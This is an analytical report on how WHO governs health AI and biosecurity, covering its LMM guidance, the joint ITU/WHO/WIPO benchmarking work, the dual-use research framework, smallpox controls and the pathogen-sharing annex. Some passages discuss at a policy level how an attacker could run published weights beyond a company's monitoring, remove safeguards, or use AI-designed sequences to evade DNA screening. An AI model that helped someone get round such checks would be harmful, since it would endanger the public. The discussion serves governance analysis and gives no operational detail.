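At deployment, the hospital trains its doctors, warns them about errors and can switch the assistant off, but none of this affects someone outside the hospital. An independent audit after large-scale release could cover the chatbot too, but it would compare outcomes by age, race or disability to find unequal treatment. One malicious user among millions would not show up in those figures. WHO's proposal to hold companies responsible for false or toxic output would not cover his case either, because the help he received was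 correct. Victims of the outbreak might have a claim under WHO's recommendation on liability, but they would first have to learn that a model had played a part, and the harm would already have happened.

Several recommendations could make the attacker's work easier. WHO wants data protection law to cover whatever users type into a model, but a company has to look at conversations and keep some of them to spot an attacker. This conflict seems manageable, since a law could allow limited monitoring for serious threats. The recommendation on open models is harder to reconcile with security. If the company had built its model with public money, WHO would want the government to require wide access. If that meant publishing the weights, the attacker could run the model on his own computer, where the company could not see his questions or cut him off, and he could try to remove its safeguards. Withdrawing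 a harmful model, as WHO advises, would no longer work because the company could not recall the copies. A government could avoid this by testing a model for dangerous capabilities before deciding how openly to release it, but WHO does not include that step.

### International governance

The guidance ends with a short chapter on international rules. WHO fears a "race to the bottom", in which companies ignore safety to be first to market and governments ignore it to get ahead of their rivals. It wants governments to develop these rules together and set enforceable standards.

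WHO describes several forms this could take, without choosing between them. Governments could jointly fund a public research agency, modelled on the European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN), that would run large AI projects and share the results openly. Under a separate proposal, such a body would build the most advanced and risky AI in a highly secure facility, and it would be illegal for anyone else to try. Some world leaders and technology executives want a global framework similar to the treaties on nuclear arms.

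These proposals would affect biological risk differently. Openly sharing results would spread a dangerous capability, while a secure facility would contain it but give one institution exclusive control of the most powerful models. WHO lists exclusive control by developers as a risk but does not discuss whether a public monopoly would be any better. In making the nuclear comparison, WHO also does not suggest what inspectors would look for or who would employ them.

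WHO's one recommendation in the chapter is that governments develop the rules collectively, and that rich countries must not shape them alone or mainly with the largest technology companies. Otherwise, WHO argues, most of humanity would have no say, and AI could prove dangerous or ineffective in the countries that might benefit most. Adam (2024) reported this warning in *Medical AI could be 'dangerous' for poorer nations, WHO warns*. The argument applies at least as well to AI-enabled outbreaks, which can spread to countries that had no part in building or regulating the model.

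WHO does not claim this role for itself, although nearly every government belongs to it. It calls for more cooperation across the United Nations system, and for a network that would also include development banks, regional organisations, businesses and civil society. It offers its global strategy on digital health and its 2023 principles for regulators as contributions. It does not propose to license, test or inspect models itself. According to a summary of the recommendations on the UN Innovation Network's website, governments have "the primary responsibility to set standards".

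Only one recommendation names WHO as an actor. Under it, governments and "international agencies such as WHO" should issue target product profiles, which describe the characteristics that buyers want in LMMs for health care. WHO could write into a profile that developers must have tested the underlying model for dangerous capabilities. Ministries could then insist on this when they buy, which would give developers who want health contracts a reason to test. The requirement would do little about biological AI models that are not sold to hospitals.

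### Criticism and revision

Published criticism has mostly concerned definitions and practical detail. In *Large multi-modal models* (*Croatian Medical Journal*), Sonicki (2024) doubts that many visitors to WHO's website know what an LMM is. The abbreviation is not yet settled, and statisticians already use "multimodal" for a distribution with several peaks. Sonicki also objects that WHO seems to equate AI with machine learning, which other researchers regard as only part of the field. The objection has some merit when governments turn guidance into law, because a vague definition makes it harder to tell which models a rule covers.

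A 2026 paper, *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, compares WHO's 2021 and 2024 guidance with other frameworks. It rates WHO's coverage of an AI system's life cycle as "partial" and its indicators for measuring progress as "limited". The paper proposes a rival framework, and gaps in WHO's guidance strengthen the case for it. The life-cycle rating seems harsh for the 2024 document, which covers a model from its training data to audits after release. The rating on indicators is fairer, since a health ministry could adopt every recommendation and still not know what result a model must achieve to pass.

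WHO acknowledged in 2024 that the guidance might need revision because companies would soon release more powerful models. Companies have since done so several times, but WHO does not seem to have published a revised edition or a formal reply to critics. In May 2026 WHO still listed the January 2024 text among its guidance on AI.

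## The joint AI-for-health work with ITU and WIPO

WHO's ethics guidance does not specify how well an AI tool must perform before a hospital can rely on it. From 2018 to 2023 WHO worked on that problem with ITU, which sets international technical standards for telecommunications, through the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health (FG-AI4H). In July 2023 WHO, ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright, launched a successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health (GI-AI4H). This joint work comes closer to testing models than any of WHO's other work on AI.

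### The focus group, 2018 to 2023

Study Group 16, one of ITU's standards committees, set up the focus group at a meeting in Ljubljana in July 2018. According to ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*, the group was meant to establish a standard way of assessing AI tools for diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions. In the foreword to the group's final report, *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, ITU describes the work as part of its commitment to shaping AI through standards. ITU has long experience of getting companies and governments to agree on technical specifications, and WHO could add medical knowledge and its links to health ministries, which would have to use the results.

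Anyone could take part for free. Seven working groups wrote general guidance on subjects such as ethics, regulation, data quality and clinical evaluation. Twenty-four topic groups each took one area of health, such as radiology, symptom assessment or outbreak detection, and applied the guidance to it. The managers met every week, and the full group met 19 times in five years.

The group had completed 36 documents, fewer than planned, when it closed on 30 September 2023. It sent them to Study Group 16 as material for future ITU standards, and WHO also published several of them. The group also built the Open Code Initiative, a software platform for running assessments, which ITU describes only as a proof of concept. Experts volunteered their time, and two grants from Fondation Botnar, a Swiss foundation, helped pay for the platform and for meetings with participants from poorer countries.

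WHO's regulatory considerations on AI for health, published in October 2023, also came out of the focus group. Its working group on regulation, which included regulators, academics and people from industry, prepared the text. It covers documentation, risk management throughout a product's life, validation for an intended use, data quality, privacy, and cooperation between regulators and everyone else involved. WHO offers these as things for regulators to consider, not as rules. The emphasis on intended use makes sense for a medical device, but a regulator who checks whether a tool does what its developer claims has no particular reason to look for other capabilities, including those that could be misused to cause biological harm.

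### How the benchmark was meant to work

The focus group's central idea was that someone other than the developer should test each tool, on data the developer had never seen.

A topic group began by defining a health task precisely enough to test. In malaria, for example, the task could be to decide whether a microscope image of a patient's blood shows parasites. The group wrote up the definition in a topic description document.

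The testers then needed data with known correct answers, which they had to keep secret. A developer who has seen the test can train on it, deliberately or not, and a high score is then weak evidence of how well the tool will work on new patients. The Argentine algorithm for predicting teenage pregnancy had this flaw. In *Data handling* (2023), the focus group identified obeying the laws on personal health data and not disclosing its test data as the two main issues for its data policy.

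The next choice was the metric. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a tool correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Many tools produce a risk score instead of a yes-or-no answer, and testers often judge these by the "area under the curve" (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1.0.

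Finally, the testers would run the tool, calculate its score and report the result in a standard form, so that a ministry could compare products. A good score would not show that patients do better with the tool. The group wrote separate documents on technical tests and on clinical evaluation, and ITU lists both among the group's publications.

For example, Alexandre Chiavegatto Filho of the University of São Paulo presented the work of the topic group on maternal and child health in March 2025, according to ITU's meeting report. The model used five facts that health workers routinely record to predict which newborns would die: the mother's age, the place and mode of delivery, the baby's birth weight and the length of the pregnancy. It had an AUC of 0.91, and more than 90% of the babies who died were among the 5% it rated at highest risk.

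Suppose 100,000 babies are born and 2,000 die. The model would flag 5,000 babies, including more than 1,800 of the 2,000 who die. Up to 3,200 of the flagged babies would have survived anyway, but a hospital could still concentrate its care on one baby in 20. The two published figures are hard to reconcile, because a model that finds 90% of deaths in so small a group would normally have an AUC above 0.92. They may come from different tests, and a standard report would make clear whether they do.

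Filho also warned that algorithms trained in large cities do much worse in rural areas. His group used records of 500,000 pregnancies in eight countries and found that models trained on data from several countries did better than those trained on data from one. This suggests that a benchmark needs secret test data from many places, which makes it more expensive and legally harder to build.

The method stalled at roughly that point. In its final report, ITU calls the focus group's documents a solid starting point for a benchmarking framework but says the work is "far from complete". The malaria topic group has had a similar experience. Rose Nakasi's team at Makerere University in Uganda built a system that photographs blood samples through an ordinary microscope, using a smartphone and a 3D-printed adapter. The team reported excellent results, with AUCs between 0.97 and 1.00, but these are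 the developers' own figures. In March 2025, more than six years after the focus group began, a standard benchmark for malaria tools was still one of the topic group's aims.

Large language models also became popular when the focus group was about to close, and ITU says the group did not address them. An answer about parasites in a photograph is much easier to grade than advice from a chatbot, which may answer the same question differently each time.

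ICT&health's *WHO shifts healthcare AI towards real-world implementation* (2026) describes another approach the Global Initiative has since tried. In the Initiative's Benchmarking Challenge, hospitals contribute clinical tasks and data and decide how to measure performance. They don't give the data to the model's developer, and the developer doesn't have to disclose the model to them. The organisers judge proposed solutions on correctness, secrecy and cost. If this works, it would remove the need for a central store of patient data, and it might interest people who run dangerous-capability tests, since they also have to keep their test material secret.

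### From focus group to Global Initiative

ITU, WHO and WIPO launched the Global Initiative on 5 July 2023 at the AI for Good summit. WHO says the focus group had recognised the need for a permanent structure. According to WIPO, ITU works on technical standards, WHO on guidance for the safe and ethical use of AI in health systems, and WIPO on intellectual property. WIPO's arrival widened the work beyond whether a tool performs well to how its inventor can own, license and sell it.

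The initiative's three published priorities are "enable", "facilitate" and "implement". Under "enable", the agencies write standards, guidance and policies, including the benchmarking documents they took over from the focus group. Under "facilitate", they share knowledge between countries and pool money. Under "implement", they help countries introduce AI on a large scale, and ITU's target for a first phase is 12 to 18 countries. In *Global Initiative on AI for Health*, WHO says it wants to make AI in health care "the norm". All three priorities therefore aim to increase the use of AI, though "enable" also covers making it safe.

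The initiative's first meeting took place in Riyadh from 30 October to 2 November 2023. Nearly 400 people from 42 countries attended, 42% of them online. They drafted definitions of the three priorities and drew up a provisional list of working groups and 15 topic groups. On 6 December, the officials managing the transition suspended all of this work because ITU, WHO and WIPO had not yet signed a memorandum of understanding on how to run the initiative. ITU's *Preliminary Report of the 1st Workshop and Meeting* repeats the suspension notice after its plans for group deadlines, online calls, press releases and the website.

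The steering committee first met in September 2024, more than a year after the launch, according to ITU's *Global Initiative on AI for Health Meeting*. The second general meeting, which the Riyadh participants had expected in March 2024, took place in March 2025. WHO published its guidance on LMMs during the suspension, through its own expert group. Joint work among the three agencies seems to have been slower than WHO's work alone, which is a drawback when companies release stronger models every few months.

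### The four working groups in Singapore

The second meeting, at the National University of Singapore from 17 to 19 March 2025, was smaller and more practical. It had 151 participants, only 40 of them in person. They spent much of the first day in four working groups.

The data group wants to make health data easier to find and use. It promotes Croissant, a standard way of describing datasets so that computers can find and load them, and plans to index health datasets while leaving them on their owners' servers. It is also designing a protocol for exchanging data and models that would attach a digital signature, a record of where the data came from and a statement of the uses the owner permits.

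The evaluation group's main audience is ministries of health. It decided to organise its work by need, such as triage or remote monitoring, instead of by technology, such as chatbots. It wants to help a ministry judge whether a tool is ready for clinical use, achieves its goals and is worth the money. The group said it was "not positioned to certify or evaluate specific tools". This seems a retreat from the focus group's plan to hold secret test data and run the tests itself, since each country would now have to do its own testing with the evaluation group's toolkit. Many of the countries that most need help have few people who could do that.

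Prathiba Singh, a judge of the Delhi High Court, presented the regulatory group's plan for a template law that governments could adapt. The group had compared laws in more than 60 jurisdictions and aimed to finish a draft by June 2025. The draft would cover liability, privacy, technical standards and incentives for innovation. Some members also proposed a treaty under which countries would recognise one another's approvals of health AI, but the group accepted this only as a long-term goal. That was probably right, since the three agencies had needed over a year to agree on their own arrangements.

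The intellectual property group met for the first time and planned advice for policymakers and inventors. The ethics working group did not hold its own session on the first day. Andreas Reis of WHO reported that nearly 30,000 people had taken WHO's online course on AI ethics, and that WHO planned guidance on chatbots and on neurotechnology.

### The 2026 guidelines

In July 2026, WHO, ITU and WIPO presented joint guidelines in Geneva, *AI-enabled Health Innovation and IP: From Idea to Impact*. The guidelines advise inventors on intellectual property, regulation and health data at each stage of a health AI product, from the first idea to international sales. They are non-binding, according to Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*.

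The agencies mainly advise companies to combine several kinds of protection. A company might patent a technical method but keep its datasets, training methods and model weights as trade secrets, according to Mondaq's *From Idea To Impact*, a summary in the legal press. The agencies also recommend licences that differ by region or medical use, so that a company can charge full price in a rich country and let a local partner make the product cheaply in a poorer one. Cloud services can have different prices for the same reason.

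Some of these arrangements would also make misuse harder, because a company that keeps its weights secret can control who uses the model. But the agencies recommend them for commercial reasons and to widen access, and WHO's 2024 guidance works against such control by asking governments to require wide access to models built with public money. A licence that limits a model to one medical use restrains only people who sign it and fear being sued.

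The third general meeting, in Hangzhou from 16 to 18 September 2026, focused on AI that health services already use. The agencies had invited short accounts of such projects, with evidence of results and lessons for others. In the invitation, *Global call for AI for health case studies*, WHO and its partners state that they do not necessarily endorse the projects they choose.

### Who decides, who pays and what they can require

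The Global Initiative is a collaboration between three UN agencies and was not created by a treaty. A steering committee of nine, three from each agency, makes the final decisions and should meet at least twice a year. A joint secretariat does the daily work. Governments take part as hosts, participants and members of groups, but they do not vote on decisions, so a ministry could argue against a document but not block it.

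The joint work's obvious weakness is funding. The focus group had relied on volunteers and two grants, and ITU's account of its successor's launch mentions no guaranteed budget. In Singapore, the data group still relied on volunteers and in-kind contributions, and the evaluation group was discussing which foundations and governments to approach. WHO was seeking funds to include people who could not pay their own way. Until it finds the money, experts with rich employers will probably have more influence on the results than regulators from small countries.

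Companies are closely involved. The Singapore participants included people from the drug company Roche, the Chinese telecoms operator China Unicom and several health start-ups. In the provisional list from Riyadh, one employee of Ada Health, a German company that makes a symptom-checking app, co-chaired the clinical evaluation group, and another co-chaired the topic group on symptom assessment. Their expertise is useful, but they would be helping to write the tests for products like their own. WHO, ITU or WIPO checks new working group members for conflicts of interest, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

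The companies that matter most for AI-enabled biological risk are largely missing from the joint work. Microsoft employees were on the Riyadh agenda, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google appears among the Singapore participants.

The initiative cannot impose requirements on governments, hospitals or companies. Its documents take effect only if a country puts them into law or an ITU committee turns them into a standard, and ITU standards are normally voluntary. National regulators do have legal powers, and some are joining a separate network run by HealthAI, a Geneva non-profit that helps governments regulate AI in health. The network recently added Zambia, the Philippines and Brazil, and is building a system for regulators to warn one another when an AI tool causes problems. The United States and China are not formal members. HealthAI is linked to the Global Initiative through its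 chief executive, Ricardo Baptista Leite, who was a provisional co-chair of the initiative's regulatory group.

### Biosecurity and misuse

No working group or topic group at the Riyadh or Singapore meeting focused on biosecurity or deliberate misuse. No talk on the Riyadh agenda was about either, and none of the 151 Singapore participants came from a biosecurity organisation. The report of the Singapore discussions does not address whether a model could help someone cause an outbreak. Speakers mostly raised the risks of errors, bias, loss of privacy and unclear liability. One speaker, for instance, worried that a chatbot might wrongly tell people that an airborne virus spreads through water.

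Infectious disease comes up as a problem AI can help with. The focus group had a topic group on outbreak detection and a special group on digital tools in the COVID-19 pandemic. Outbreak detection was still on the provisional list in Riyadh, but was not among the six topic groups that presented their work in Singapore. The remark in Singapore that came closest to biosecurity was from Ayelet Berman of the National University of Singapore, who asked whether intellectual property rights might slow the sharing of pathogen data during a pandemic. She was concerned that too few people would get the data, and did not raise the risk that the wrong people might get them.

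The data group's protocol is the only piece of this work that could fairly easily serve biosecurity as well as health. Its record of permitted uses and its check on who is asking could help control access to sensitive pathogen data as well as to patients' scans. But the group designed it for privacy and commercial terms, and it could help only if a dataset's owner had already decided that the data were dangerous.

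WHO has also recently addressed AI and biosecurity together, outside the initiative. In October 2026, Tedros and South Korea's health minister, Jeong Eun-kyeong, presented a joint declaration on AI in health, as ABC Color reported in *Corea del Sur y la OMS adoptan una declaración conjunta* (2026). The South Korean health ministry says it calls for oversight in proportion to the risks of using AI, and for using AI to detect health crises and strengthen cybersecurity and biosecurity. The ministry describes AI as a tool for biosecurity, but the declaration could still give WHO an opening to discuss AI as a threat to biosecurity, since oversight in proportion to risk would be hard to limit to hospital software.

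## WHO's separate work on biosecurity and dual-use research

WHO's advice on dangerous biological research comes mainly from people who had no part in its AI ethics guidance. The central text is WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022). Five expert groups contributed to it, and at least three were meeting when WHO launched the ethics guidance in June 2021. The groups' members included a scientist from Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, and an official from the UN office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. WHO's research department did help to run both projects.

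### The 2022 framework

WHO uses "biorisk" for harm from accidents, unexpected results and deliberate misuse, and recommends three kinds of protection. Biosafety prevents accidental exposure or release. Laboratory biosecurity prevents theft, misuse and deliberate release. Oversight of dual-use research covers work whose results could do harm even if no pathogen leaves the laboratory. WHO gives the example of researchers trying to control mice as pests who accidentally made the mousepox virus more virulent. The danger lay in what they had learned, so better locks and protective clothing would not have helped.

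Like the AI guidance, the framework is non-binding and starts from values. Its nine values include health, safety and security, responsible stewardship of science, fairness, openness, social justice and justice between generations. Users then follow a six-step approach to consider the people involved, the values at stake, the available tools and the questions they need to answer. The tools range from laws and funding conditions to codes of ethics, review boards and training.

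WHO gives responsibilities to ten groups and provides checklists for seven of them: governments, scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers and editors, civil society, and the private sector. For example, a virologist who wants to find out which mutations help a virus to spread should consider possible misuse before she applies for funding. Her university, the funder and the journal can then each ask for changes or refuse. Several people therefore have a chance to notice a problem, but each may assume that somebody else has checked, and only a government can make the checks compulsory.

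WHO says that AI, chemistry and nanotechnology are converging with the life sciences, and that this is one reason rules lag behind research. It also says it wants to reach people who work in AI. But none of its seven practical scenarios is about an AI model. The closest is about DNA synthesis, since somebody who designs a virus on a computer still has to turn the design into physical DNA.

The framework is more cautious about data than WHO's AI guidance. WHO warns in the framework that large DNA databases and other biological data have dual-use potential and need secure management. In its AI guidance, WHO worried that too few researchers would have access to AlphaFold and ESMFold, which were trained on this kind of data. A government that follows both would have to decide for itself when to share a biological AI model and when to restrict it.

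### What WHO has done with the framework

WHO's advisory group of 20 experts on dual-use research first met in January 2024. According to WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* page, members serve two years and advise on priorities, new technologies and the oversight of research. WHO lists AI among the relevant disciplines. Most members hold posts in biosafety, public health, microbiology, government or law, and none is at an AI company or AI research institute. Some may know a good deal about AI, but WHO would probably need outside help to judge a model's capabilities. WHO can also ask the group for advice on a reporting mechanism, which might be useful if governments wanted reports of AI-related incidents.

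The *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) from the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of countries and organisations working on outbreak preparedness, supports putting the framework into practice. WHO has also produced an online course in several languages, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research*. In September 2025 it met journal publishers and editors, who named AI as one of the things that make dangerous research harder to assess. WHO's report on the meeting, *Governance of dual-use research*, recommends more expertise in emerging fields and better management of sensitive data and code. Code matters here because the most dangerous part of a paper on a biological AI model may be the model itself, which the researchers could post online before any journal sees the paper.

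WHO is also testing the framework in Uganda. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* introduces the pilot by saying that the convergence of life sciences, biotechnology and AI could help prevent, diagnose and treat disease, but warns that people could misuse dual-use research or cause harmful biological events by accident. This links AI to biological misuse more closely than WHO's ethics guidance does, though the warning concerns dual-use research in general and does not cover what an AI model might add to the risk.

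WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research*, published on 5 February 2026, does not mention AI. The omission is surprising because WHO calls the pace of scientific change a key challenge. The seven answers explain how governments, laboratory heads, research institutions, biodefence scientists, journal editors, companies, and the public and young people can use the framework. WHO concedes that the framework does not explicitly refer to biodefence research, but says that its tools and checklists apply there equally. It could have said the same about companies that build biological AI models. Instead, the answer on the private sector is about companies "operating in the life sciences domain", which would cover a drug company but perhaps not the developer of a chatbot.

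In the same document, WHO announces a Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool to support national laws and guidelines. The tool was still "forthcoming" in February 2026. If WHO included a question about AI-assisted research, governments would have to find out who oversees it in their country, and many would probably find that nobody does.

### The 2024 laboratory guidance and AI

WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* is much more direct about AI. WHO published it in June 2024, five months after the guidance on large multimodal models, to replace a 2006 edition. It says that AI could support laboratory work, for instance in diagnosis or in monitoring security cameras, but that some AI technologies might make it easier to create material that could be used as a biological weapon.

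WHO's first example is that protein language models, which researchers use to find new drugs, could also help develop toxic compounds. It adds that AI could make it easier to synthesise dangerous viruses or more transmissible strains. WHO therefore says that AI models "need to be built in ways that do not increase those risks". This is WHO's clearest statement on developers' duties in this area, but it is one sentence in a document for laboratories. WHO does not say how a developer would show that a model meets the requirement, or who would check.

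WHO's other concerns about AI, which are invented references, biased or false results, weak ethical standards in design and slow regulation, could have come from its ethics guidance. WHO worries that language models will mislead people who rely on them, but does not discuss novices who get correct answers from them. The guidance therefore covers the risk from biological AI models better than the risk from chatbots. The contributors included Rohit Malpani, the lead writer of the 2021 ethics guidance, which may explain the mixture of concerns from WHO's two lines of work.

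The procedure WHO recommends for laboratories would catch some misuse of AI. Before starting a project, researchers ask whether it could produce, for example, a pathogen that spreads more easily or evades vaccines. They also ask whether the data, methods or products could be misused, and whether a release could endanger people, animals or the environment. If any answer is yes, the work may be "high-consequence research" and needs a risk assessment. The institution's biosafety committee reviews the work first, and a national regulator provides a second tier of oversight.

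If a university team asked a biological AI model to propose changes to a virus and planned to make the altered virus, the committee should see the plan before lab work begins. WHO suggests that members include people who understand bioinformatics and emerging technologies. But a company that trains the model on public data and never handles a pathogen may have no such committee. The system also misses people who work at home, and WHO acknowledges that do-it-yourself biology can evade regulation.

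WHO has some means of checking countries' biosafety and biosecurity. Governments report on both in their self-assessments under the International Health Regulations (IHR). Visiting experts also assess them as one of 19 areas in joint external evaluations of a country's readiness for health emergencies, but only if the government invites them. Both kinds of review assess whether a country has a working system and do not inspect individual experiments.

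The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, paid for the development and publication of the 2024 guidance. The United States says it has left WHO, so a new edition with more on AI may need another donor.

### Smallpox

WHO comes closest to inspecting laboratories and setting hard limits in its work on variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980. WHO had asked laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to an authorised laboratory, and by the mid-1980s only two countries officially kept the virus. Today the two authorised repositories are the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre in Siberia.

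A WHO committee reviews proposals for research on the live smallpox virus. WHO also sends international teams to inspect the two laboratories that hold it, normally every two years, and publishes their findings. The inspections cover areas including containment, staff training, security and emergency plans. The World Health Assembly decides whether to keep the stocks. In 1996 it recommended destroying them in 1999, but it then allowed Russia and the United States to keep them for research on vaccines, tests and drugs. Since 2002 it has not set a new date.

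WHO's recommendations on smallpox DNA are unusually precise. Under them, a laboratory outside the two repositories may not hold more than 20% of the virus's genome or synthesise all of it, and needs WHO's permission for pieces longer than 500 base pairs (the letters of DNA). The recommendations do not bind governments as a treaty would, and their force comes partly from national law. In the United States, for example, it is a crime to produce or possess the virus without authorisation.

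The system has a good record at the places it covers. Neither authorised repository has had a known release, and there has been no known case of smallpox since 1978, when a laboratory in Birmingham, England, was the source of a fatal infection. Russia and the United States have accepted inspections even when relations between them were poor, and staff from both CDC and VECTOR contributed to the 2024 laboratory guidance.

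WHO's record is weaker on smallpox stocks that it does not know about or cannot examine. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said that the Soviet Union produced smallpox for weapons in the 1980s, when it already hosted an authorised repository. In 2014 American officials found forgotten vials of the virus, some still viable, in a government building near Washington. They reported the find and invited WHO to witness the destruction. Canadian scientists later made horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by post, and published the work in 2018. The experiment did not break WHO's rules on smallpox, but it showed that destroying or guarding every sample would no longer be enough.

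WHO could set up this system because eradication had removed the virus from nature, few laboratories still held it, and almost no one had a commercial reason to keep it. The two most powerful countries wanted to retain their stocks and accepted the same rules, while other governments wanted protection from a disease their populations were losing immunity to. A capable AI model differs on most of these points. It is commercially valuable, a private company usually controls it, and if the company publishes the weights, nobody can count the copies. The DNA limit is perhaps the more useful precedent, since it governs information as well as samples, but WHO could set it only because scientists already knew the sequence they wanted to restrict.

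### The 2012 dispute over bird flu research

Smallpox research needs WHO's approval, but most dual-use research does not. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made viruses carrying features of H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. Scientists use ferrets because the animals catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to learn whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic, and submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

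In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone repeat the work. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause experiments of this kind. The next month WHO brought together the two research leaders, the journals, other flu experts and representatives of countries that had supplied the viruses. Participants concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing shortened versions quickly. They saw no practical way to give the missing details only to people who needed them, and they wanted time to explain the research to the public and review its safety.

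In March the American board examined revised manuscripts and supported publishing both, though it was divided over Fouchier's. The Dutch government required him to obtain an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's study in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

WHO's meeting was probably useful. It gave countries that had supplied viruses a voice in a dispute that had been mostly American, and its preference for full publication prevailed. But the American board had also seen new information before it changed its mind, so it is hard to know how much WHO's advice counted. WHO could not stop publication or order a change to an experiment. The journals, the researchers' funders and the two governments had those powers. If a company announced an AI model today that could design dangerous viruses, WHO could again call a meeting quickly, but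 the company and its government would decide what to release.

### Detecting an outbreak and finding its cause

WHO has firmer powers once people fall ill. Under the IHR, a government should assess an unusual health event within 48 hours and notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that it may be of international concern. WHO can also act on reports from other sources by asking the government to verify them, and it expects a first reply within 24 hours. These rules also cover deliberate outbreaks, which may look natural at first.

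The 2024 amendments created a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", for a fast-spreading disease that threatens to overwhelm health systems and needs a coordinated international response. They also asked each country to name an authority to carry out the IHR, and set up a committee of governments to support this. They added no duties for AI developers. According to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article from a Canadian outlet hostile to the Pandemic Agreement, the United States rejected the amendments. An outbreak that began there would therefore fall outside the newest rules.

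WHO uses AI to find outbreaks through a system called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources. It collects large numbers of news articles and other public reports, sorts and translates them, and shows the ones that may describe a threat to analysts, who decide what needs checking. The system picked up a report of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and WHO released a new version with more AI features in October 2025. This use of AI can improve biosecurity by shortening the time between the first reports of an outbreak and the response. But it would not detect somebody asking a chatbot for help causing an outbreak months before it began, and it is less useful where there are few local journalists or where a government censors them.

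Finding out how an outbreak began is much harder, because WHO investigators can work in a country only if its government lets them. WHO's experts went to Wuhan in early 2021 with China's agreement. In 2025 another WHO advisory group reported that China had still not supplied all the data the group needed to assess how the pandemic started. A government whose scientists or companies might be to blame would have a strong reason to withhold data too.

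A government that suspects a biological attack can ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, and he can send a team under a standing procedure called the Secretary-General's Mechanism. WHO agreed in 2011 to support such investigations with medical and technical expertise, and its staff took part in the 2013 investigation of chemical weapons in Syria. The Mechanism has so far been used only for alleged chemical attacks, so it is untested on a disease outbreak. The UN leads the investigation. WHO helps establish what made people ill and how to treat them, but it is not responsible for identifying the attacker.

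This division protects WHO to some extent, because health ministries may share less with an agency that gathers evidence against them. WHO still needs contact with the security organisations, and has an advisory group on the links between health and security. According to WHO, the group met INTERPOL, the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban and the UN's disarmament office in Geneva in July 2024. An investigator who suspected that AI was involved would also need the developer's records of what users had asked, but none of these arrangements requires a company to hand them over.

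### Sharing pathogens under the Pandemic Agreement

The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement raises the question of who should have access to dangerous biological data. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential in return for access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that others develop from them. Developing countries want that access to be enforceable because they waited far longer than rich countries for COVID-19 vaccines.

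On 10 February 2026, five days after WHO published its questions and answers, a group of critics warned Member States in IT for Change's *Biosecurity Issues in the PABS Negotiations* (2026) that the draft annex neglected security. Third World Network, another signatory, publicised the letter in *Scientists Warn of Critical Biosecurity Gaps in Pandemic Agreement* (2026). That headline slightly overstates the role of scientists, since only five of the 24 signatories were scientific organisations and four were academics. The other 15 were civil society groups, several of which campaign on farming, biodiversity or development.

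Companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences, but the signatories say AI can already design new sequences that get past such checks. Anyone who has a virus's sequence may also be able to build the virus without a sample. The signatories conclude that governments should control access earlier, when somebody downloads the data. Many pathogen databases do not require users to log in.

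They asked for five changes. Everyone who receives samples or sequences should be identified and accept enforceable safety duties. Researchers should have to tell WHO about work that makes a pathogen more dangerous. Laboratories and databases in the system should keep open records of access and answer to Member States. Users should report accidents, infections and breaches of their computer systems. The system should be able to trace samples and data as they move.

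To support the claim that coordinated malicious use is more than theoretical, the signatories cite a 2023 classroom exercise in which students asked chatbots how someone might obtain a pandemic virus. This is weak evidence because nobody tried to make a virus and there was no comparison group using only the internet, so the exercise does not measure uplift. The point about access does not depend on the exercise, because registration would leave a record if somebody misused the data, even if AI gave them no help.

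The proposals would only partly affect AI developers. A company that wanted new sequences to train a biological AI model would have to register, and its contract could limit how it used them. But developers can already download sequences from public databases, and training would not preserve a sequence's tracking number, because the model does not store its data as separate labelled files. Registration could therefore help with pathogens discovered later, but would do little about what existing models have learned.

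Neither WHO nor the governments negotiating the annex seem to have published a direct reply to the letter. The main counterarguments come from the negotiations. In *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, an analysis for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Buder (2026) reports that the European Union and other industrialised countries opposed blanket contracts applying from the earliest stage of research. They argued that such contracts could slow research, burden small companies and encourage people to avoid the system. Avoidance matters for security too, because WHO cannot trace samples that laboratories exchange outside its system.

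The case for open data is also strong. In January 2020 scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus online, and vaccine developers began work within days. A one-minute login would probably not have delayed them, but a review lasting weeks would have. It is therefore more useful to debate how fast registration would be and who could refuse it. The signatories themselves worry that governments could impose politically motivated restrictions on legitimate science.

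Some of the pressure for tracing comes from demands for benefit-sharing and has little to do with security. In December 2025 more than 80 countries, mainly from the African group and a group of developing countries, had already proposed standard contracts that would tie access to benefits. A country can claim its share only if it can show that a company used its virus. Third World Network and its allies also support that aim, so the security argument helps a cause they already had. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it may explain why governments that oppose the contracts are wary of it.

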